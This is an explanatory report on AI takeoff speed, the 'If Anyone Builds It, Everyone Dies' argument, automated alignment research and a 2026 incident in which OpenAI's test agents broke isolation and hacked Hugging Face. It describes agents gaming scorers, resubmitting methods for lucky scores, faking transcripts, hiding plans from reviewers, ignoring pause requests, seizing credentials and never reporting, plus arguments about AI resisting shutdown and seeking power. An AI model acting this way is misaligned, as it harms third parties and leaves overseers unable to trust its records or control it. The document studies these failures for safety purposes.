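A company could double the speed of its research without starting an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to add enough research effort to make the next one come even sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this effect would have to be in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

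They measured ability in points on Epoch AI's index. Their calculation is easiest to follow in terms of doublings.

1. Across past models, each doubling of training computing power added about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the software has the same effect.
2. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady.
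3. For AI to supply that effort by itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort. This requires an increase of about 15 percent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it made them less productive. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in the company's poll, the gain is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, 4.5 points add less than 50 percent to research effort, but the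 loop requires an increase of 100 percent. A gain of 15 percent per point would require AI to make staff about nine times as productive.

Even 9 percent is probably too high, because the poll probably overstates the gain and research requires more than human labour. If AI only doubled the speed of research, which is a larger speedup than Anthropic believed it had in August, the gain would be about 4 percent per point.

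However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Suppose AI made researchers 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and 4 times as productive after all sixteen. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but it would have been about 2 percent per point over the first eight and 16 percent over the last eight. The loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

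The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold each year, as Epoch AI's higher estimate suggests, the same formula lowers the threshold from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the 4 percent estimate would not. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on two rough numbers, and a plausible change in either could reverse it.

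In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, which could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They also want experiments that measure how much each gain in AI ability adds to productivity.

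A loop above the threshold might not stay there, because AI may improve some parts of the training process much more than others. Suppose two parts each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 51, so overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on the improved part can save at most one more unit. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the slower part. A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect.

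They also think an acceleration is more likely in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than across all valuable work.

### How AI researchers divide

Researchers disagreed about many of these questions before the companies published their figures. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked at non-profits, a start-up or large technology companies.

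Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Most expected gradual change, with AI first helping programmers and later doing research independently.

The participants disagreed more about the obstacles to automation. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which would make it hard to train a model to produce one.

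Anthropic answers this objection by arguing that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude can increasingly do. If that is right, AI could speed up research considerably without having great ideas. Research would still depend on people for the occasional breakthrough, unless AI's judgment also improved.

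Participants explained the divide in different ways. A researcher who had left a leading company said that insiders had seen confident objections repeatedly turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers tend to join these companies, and that the companies have to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone seem like a crackpot. So the people with the best information also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate, and so do the companies when they publish figures.

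The sample may not be representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the sample included few people from outside the United States.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected them to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. Twelve of the 25 said a company would not want to help its competitors, and ten said it might get more value from its limited computing power by using that power for research. If companies kept such systems to themselves, the public would depend even more on the figures they chose to publish. Participants were divided about fixed limits on automated research, but almost all favoured rules requiring more openness.

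Some also named evidence that would change their minds, and several of them mentioned METR's time horizon. One researcher at a leading company wanted to know when it would reach 40 hours and guessed that this might take another five doublings. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is less than one and a half doublings from 40.

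## The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Faster AI research would be less worrying if people could reliably control the systems it produced. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that building one with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

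Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI published a shorter version of the argument in *The Problem*. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued mainly about how quickly one AI could pull ahead of everyone else, whereas the book is mainly about what a superintelligence would do once it existed.

### The argument in four steps

1. Training shapes what an AI system does without fixing the goals it will pursue in new situations.
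2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. A capable system may behave well until it no longer needs to.
4. The first failure with a superintelligence may be final, so people can't learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence until people know how to make one safe. MIRI thinks working that out could take several generations of researchers.

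Developers build a modern AI system by setting up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read the system's goals from those numbers. A company that trains an assistant on customers' ratings might get a system that aims to help customers, or one that aims only for high ratings. Both would behave the same way until a customer was easy to fool, so the company can't tell from the ratings which one it has.

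MIRI's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food because that taste helped them leave more descendants. People now satisfy it with junk food, which does not help them leave more descendants.

Researchers distinguish between choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting the chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). The parents whose babysitter used cough syrup had an outer alignment problem, because their request left out part of what they wanted. If they had explained exactly what they wanted but the babysitter cared only about the money, they would have had an inner alignment problem. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, since a well-chosen goal is no use if training can't instil it.

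The claim about resources and shutdown is known as instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A system trying to prove a theorem and one trying to run a shipping company would both do better with more computers and money, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Both would also be less likely to achieve their current goals if engineers gave them new ones. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, calls this the Problem of Power-Seeking and stresses that it depends on certain assumptions.

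One assumption is that a superintelligence would pursue goals at all. MIRI argues that goal pursuit comes with the ability to do long tasks, because anyone who completes a year-long project has to notice obstacles and find ways around them. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. A system that worked this way in the real world would treat a person trying to stop it as one more obstacle.

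If the system also understood its situation, good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe, because a system with harmful goals would also behave well while it was being tested. MIRI compares safety tests to judging whether someone would abuse real power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched.

Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. MIRI argues that this stops working when a failure means people permanently lose control. It pictures a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, or about two hundred years of thought every week. It admits that experiments would slow them down. MIRI argues that people would die because the system used the land, energy and materials they depend on for something else, as builders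 clear grass from a construction site without hating it.

Some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with humans, since even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI answers that people didn't keep trading with horses after they had cars.

### What speed changes

Speed matters to the argument mainly because people have time to correct fewer mistakes when progress is faster. Suppose a thorough safety review of a new system takes three months. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, AI would advance as much during the review as it now does in thirty months, and the findings would describe a system far behind the newest one.

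The table assumes, for illustration, that ten years of progress at today's pace separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and that each three-month review begins when the last one ends.

| Pace compared with today | Progress during one review | Complete reviews before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months' worth | 40 |
| 2 | 6 months' worth | 20 |
| 5 | 15 months' worth | 8 |
| 10 | 30 months' worth | 4 |
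| 25 | 75 months' worth | 1 |

If developers typically needed five attempts to fix a serious fault, they could manage it at five times today's pace but not at ten.

A company could avoid this problem by refusing to build the next system until it had finished reviewing the last one. It would then complete all forty reviews, however fast progress could be. But at ten times today's pace, a company that waited three months would let a rival gain thirty months' worth of progress. Speed is therefore harmful mainly because of competition. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan to address this by having the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. The plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, leaving time for forty three-month reviews instead of four.

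Much of the argument holds even if takeoff is slow. Training would still leave a system's goals uncertain, resources would still be useful for nearly any goal, and a system could hide its aims for ten years as well as for ten weeks. Some system would also eventually be the first able to overpower people. But a slow takeoff would let people learn much more about similar systems before that point.

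The book's story of extinction doesn't need an intelligence explosion. A reader points out in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, that the fictional AI, Sable, considers rapidly improving itself but decides against it for now. Sable hasn't solved its own alignment problem, so a smarter version might not share its goals.

### Can training fix a system's goals?

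The comparison with evolution may be too pessimistic. Unlike evolution, developers can choose the training data, test a system in thousands of situations and retrain it if the results are bad. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison. Breeders selected for friendliness without understanding brains, and most dogs are friendly even in situations that no breeder thought of.

MIRI grants that modern training is much less random than natural selection, but responds by comparing a trained AI to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. The tiger has learned which behaviour brings punishment, but it doesn't share the trainer's wish to stay alive. A slightly smarter tiger might realise that the whipping would stop if the trainer died.

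Dogs and tigers are examples of two possible outcomes, but we can't use them to estimate how likely either is for AI. Today's systems mostly do what people ask, even in situations their developers didn't foresee, which is some evidence that training can produce the intended goals. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because none of today's systems has had a realistic chance to overpower everyone.

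### Does a system need a drive for power?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thinks that people want power because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and that even so, the smartest people often don't seek it. He argues that a machine would have such a drive only if someone built it in, and that engineers can build in limits instead.

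This is a good objection to films in which a computer wants to rule the world, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a built-in drive. Someone driving across a country stops for petrol because they need it to finish the trip, even if they have no love of petrol.

A better version of LeCun's objection is that a system can have a reason to gain power without having a good enough reason to try, just as drivers need fuel but don't usually seize the refinery. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of completing its task if it cooperates with people. Successfully seizing more resources would raise that chance to 99 percent, but one attempt in five fails and leads to shutdown. Trying this would give it only a 79 percent chance of completing the task, so it does better by cooperating.

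A much more capable system might fail to seize the resources in only one attempt in a thousand. It would then have about a 99 percent chance of completing the task if it tried to seize them, compared with 90 percent if it cooperated. Its goal would be the same as that of weaker systems, so their years of good behaviour would have been misleading.

Whether seizing resources would help a system also depends on its task. A system booking a flight might have a 99.9 percent chance of success without extra resources, so seizing them would be pointless however capable it was. The danger is greatest for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, because more power nearly always helps. Companies have strong reasons to build systems that pursue such goals.

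LeCun would add limits that the system must respect whatever its task. If these limits worked, the argument would fail even for systems with open-ended goals. But developers would have to build in the limits through training or some other method, so his answer depends on solving much the same inner alignment problem.

### Power and the world's institutions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but deny that capability automatically brings power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people get it mainly from their tools and knowledge. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever people do, so it puts its hopes in alignment or in not building the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think people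 can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

They rely partly on history. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car can't learn by crashing millions of times. Institutions also have reasons to be careful. An American tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

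Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies that control AI poorly to do worse in the market. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. Many methods of control already exist in other fields. A bank could give an AI agent access only to the accounts it needs, limit how much it can transfer in an hour and make every transfer reversible for a day. With these limits, even a misaligned agent would have little power to do harm.

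They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions would count against their view if they proved false. The one about persuasion is harder to test than it looks. In one experiment, for example, an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success wouldn't show that the AI could talk a guard into opening a vault.

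Critics reply that slow adoption doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too readily from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and therefore normal. Electricity also spread slowly, but it could not look for ways around safety controls, as an AI might.

Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also does little to limit what AI companies do with their own systems. Anthropic already has tens of thousands of agents working internally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test meant to keep them isolated. No institution had given them that access. Market punishment works only if the company survives its mistake and customers can go elsewhere, and neither would be true after the kind of failure MIRI describes.

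Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, a large omission from an argument about power. They describe a world with advanced AI but nothing they would call superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually use it, and they say they don't know what comes after that world. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the next few decades of ordinary use. It gives good reason to doubt that a system could quickly take over an economy that depends on people, permits and machinery, but it is less relevant to what would happen if someone did build a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

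### Learning from weaker systems

If progress is gradual, developers will have worked for years with systems almost as capable as the first dangerous one. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly favourable post on the book, identifies this as the main complication for the book's argument. Superintelligence built with today's methods in a world like today's might well kill everyone. But superintelligence might arrive decades later, after people have used fairly powerful AI for some time and researchers have become much better at directing it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also have to show that these changes wouldn't be enough to prevent extinction.

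In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier complained that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. She originally thought it relied on an extreme form of self-improvement, but withdrew this in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review. She still maintained that the story makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

MIRI answers that many problems don't appear until a system is capable enough to be dangerous. Suppose a shop owner tests a new cashier by leaving him alone with £50, then £500, then £5,000. Each time the cashier leaves the money alone, the owner gains some evidence about how he will behave in the next test. But a patient thief who wants £5 million will pass every one of these tests, and smaller steps between them won't reveal him.

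Weak AI systems may misbehave before they are good at hiding it. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model worked out when to lie to its evaluators, but did it badly. MIRI worries that people will see such clumsiness and conclude that there is no danger. Someone who expects gradual progress can see the same experiment as a warning that came in time.

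Whether warnings help depends on how developers respond to them. If they train a system until it appears to stop lying, they may have made it honest or taught it to lie only when nobody can tell. They would need time to find a way to distinguish these outcomes. A slow takeoff would give them that time, but they might not use it well.

### How certain is the conclusion?

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Many reviewers who took the argument seriously found this confidence unsupported. Lawfare's review calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed AI 2027 as fiction, agreed there was reason to worry but thought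 the book greatly overstated the danger.

A long argument can be less probable than any of its parts. If each of the four steps has a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66 percent. Each step would need a chance of more than 97 percent for the whole argument to reach 90 percent. The evidence about tigers, factories and chess programs does not support estimates that precise.

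Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this calculation counts only one route to disaster. For example, a system might not hide its aims, and people might still fail to stop it because they depended on it or were racing a rival. MIRI compares the future to a lottery in which nearly all the tickets lose, so not knowing which ticket we hold is no comfort. But this comparison assumes that most possible outcomes are bad, which is much of what the critics dispute.

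The book's policy conclusion can be justified with less certainty than its title expresses. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argued that nobody can be more than 90 percent confident that all will go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. A critic replied that the book argues for far more than a 10 percent chance.

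A 10 percent chance of killing everyone would justify large sacrifices to reduce it, but the size of the risk still affects which precautions make sense. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, in which governments track the relevant chips and can shut projects down. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent might prefer a decade of careful development to a halt lasting several generations, but someone who put it at 95 percent probably wouldn't.

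### AI systems as alignment researchers

The main constructive reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI could do the work of making AI safe. The pace of correction matters only relative to the pace of progress. If progress and safety reviews both become ten times as fast, there is still time for forty reviews.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea in August. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure:

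- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in a document or web page (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that the given source doesn't support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

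For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared the results and tried again.

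A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and perfect performance. If a model was honest in 60 percent of cases and training raised this to 80 percent, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which rewards improvement on every test. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another, the ordinary average would be 50 percent but the geometric mean only 30. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

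The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better in almost every comparison. But the improvements weren't always large. On sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29 percent in another.

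Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

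Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. The top score among so many attempts is likely to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the best one would appear about five points better than it was. The human researchers might also have done better with more time, and they may not represent the best people in the field.

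An experiment closer to the real problem used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on the simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt needed only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

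The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, less than half of what one doubling of training computing power has typically added. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of the people and systems trying to align it. The experiment also measured only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements in any of their experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

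The agents were fast partly because each attempt was short. On one machine, 150 half-hour training runs take about three days. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, 150 attempts would take more than a year, unless the company could afford to run many at once. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would reduce the number of corrections even if AI did all the safety research.

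### Trusting the systems that do the checking

The agents could improve their scores because people had already decided what to measure. Much alignment research has no such measure. Researchers have no agreed test of whether a system will keep behaving well once it could get away with behaving badly.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating alignment research could lead to disaster even if no AI sabotaged the work. Automated researchers might produce convincing results with a serious error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then build the next system confident that it was safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can decide to stop.

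Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If one checker misses 10 percent of serious errors, adding an equally good checker whose mistakes are independent reduces the share missed to 1 percent, while adding a copy with the same blind spots leaves it at 10 percent. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 powered the researchers, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating. Checkers from different companies might share fewer blind spots, although companies train their models on much of the same text.

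Small risks also add up if each generation of AI helps to align the next. With a 95 percent chance of success at each step, the chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is about 60 percent. People could improve these odds by going back a generation after a failure, but only if they noticed the failure.

MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align a superintelligence. Supporters of this approach can answer that the first automated researchers needn't be perfectly aligned, provided they are too weak to take over and people can check their work. This requires a period in which AI can solve the hard problems of alignment but can't yet take over. Nobody knows whether that period exists. A period that would last two years at today's pace of progress would last about ten weeks at ten times that pace.

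Researchers can test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds. This measures its success rate, but only for the kinds of error that people thought to plant. Researchers can also read what the agents write as they work. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the agents' chains of thought as well as their actions, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents had tried to copy the format of a test or disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

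Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Some agents wrote out plainly what they were doing, and one described its repeated attempts as "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent trying to hide what it was doing might not write its plan down.

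## OpenAI's agents and the limits of monitoring, July to September 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to; OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what it believed was isolation. It found out only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it.

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both dated 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

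### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it turned off the filters that stop its commercial products from doing such work. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own virtual computer without direct internet access. Some had budgets large enough to run for days.

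Some of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way because the flaw turns out to be useless. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 percent of tasks are impossible in this sense. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

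### From a request for help to a break-in

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. The note was in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found the note and worked out how to leave their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

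New arrivals often understood the cryptic messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to get the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. It is as if a student had stolen the answers to an exam, then spent the next few days trying to edit a video of herself taking it because she wrongly believed the examiner would watch it.

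The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's production servers. They eventually gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

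Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's successful attempt would help with both. The investigators also had no time to check the sorting carefully.

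One agent with a very large budget acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help other agents. When one of these agents hesitated to give up its remaining budget, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save "hundreds".

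Agents also got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and made confident predictions that proved false. By 13 July, they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer they had imagined.

### What the agents concealed, and from whom

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to falsify them. A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

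OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. This matters because a monitor is of little use if its record of what an agent did is false.

The agents aimed nearly all of this deception at automatic systems. They often reasoned about getting past the scorer or a security check, but their reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak. The clearest cases of it involved the people they were hacking. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics.

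No agent reported the attack to a person. The investigators found only three to six that considered reporting the misbehaviour they saw. One decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed login details, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it thought the attack was malicious, but it didn't alert anyone either.

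That is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems will monitor one another, but it isn't decisive. OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch for misconduct or told them how to report it. An agent whose only job was to monitor the others might have behaved differently.

The investigation itself relied on AI monitoring. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only a small part of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the rest, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Its account of the mislabelled code change did not make clear that the label was deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they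 would have noticed.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators took no payment. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table combines dates from the two investigations and from OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

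| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run but decide not to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the shared service, and staff rebuild it, which erases the messages |
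| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
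| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models, including a copy it had at first overlooked |

OpenAI's staff saw much of this as it happened. Those who investigated the alert of 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who dealt with the outage a week later didn't realise how important the agents' communication was. They closed the route they knew about, and agents found another within two days of the tests resuming. Oversight also depends on how people interpret what they see, and OpenAI's staff had treated an alignment problem as an ordinary security problem.

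Agents also continued to work on OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face locked them out. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down one group of agents may therefore not be enough if the next group can continue its work.

OpenAI could still turn the agents off once it understood what was happening, so this was not a full loss of control. But eleven weeks passed between the first note and the shutdown of the last copy.

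OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

In July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers and the moment when agents could run their own commands there, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. Agents that worked ten times as fast would have needed about 70 minutes, and a one-hour response that went exactly to plan would have had only about ten minutes to spare.

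### A badly run test or a warning?

People at Hugging Face were fairly forgiving. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

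A sceptic can go further and argue that the incident mostly resulted from a badly run test. OpenAI gave persistent agents a hacking assignment that some couldn't complete, removed the usual safeguards and then ignored the warnings. OpenAI calls the result an "outlier scenario". In a later experiment, it found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. On this reading, the incident is evidence about OpenAI's security in July, and ordinary users of its products have little to worry about.

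Much of this is right. The agents were far from superintelligent. They misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them and broke into another company's servers for no gain. Neither investigation found a plan that went beyond passing the test or helping other agents pass it.

But a system doesn't need malice to seek resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details. This is a small example of that tendency in systems people could still switch off.

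The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions, so they weren't simply obeying an order too literally. ExploitGym's instructions limited them to the intended flaw, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One justified continuing by saying that its task was "impossible" and "peers [were] doing it".

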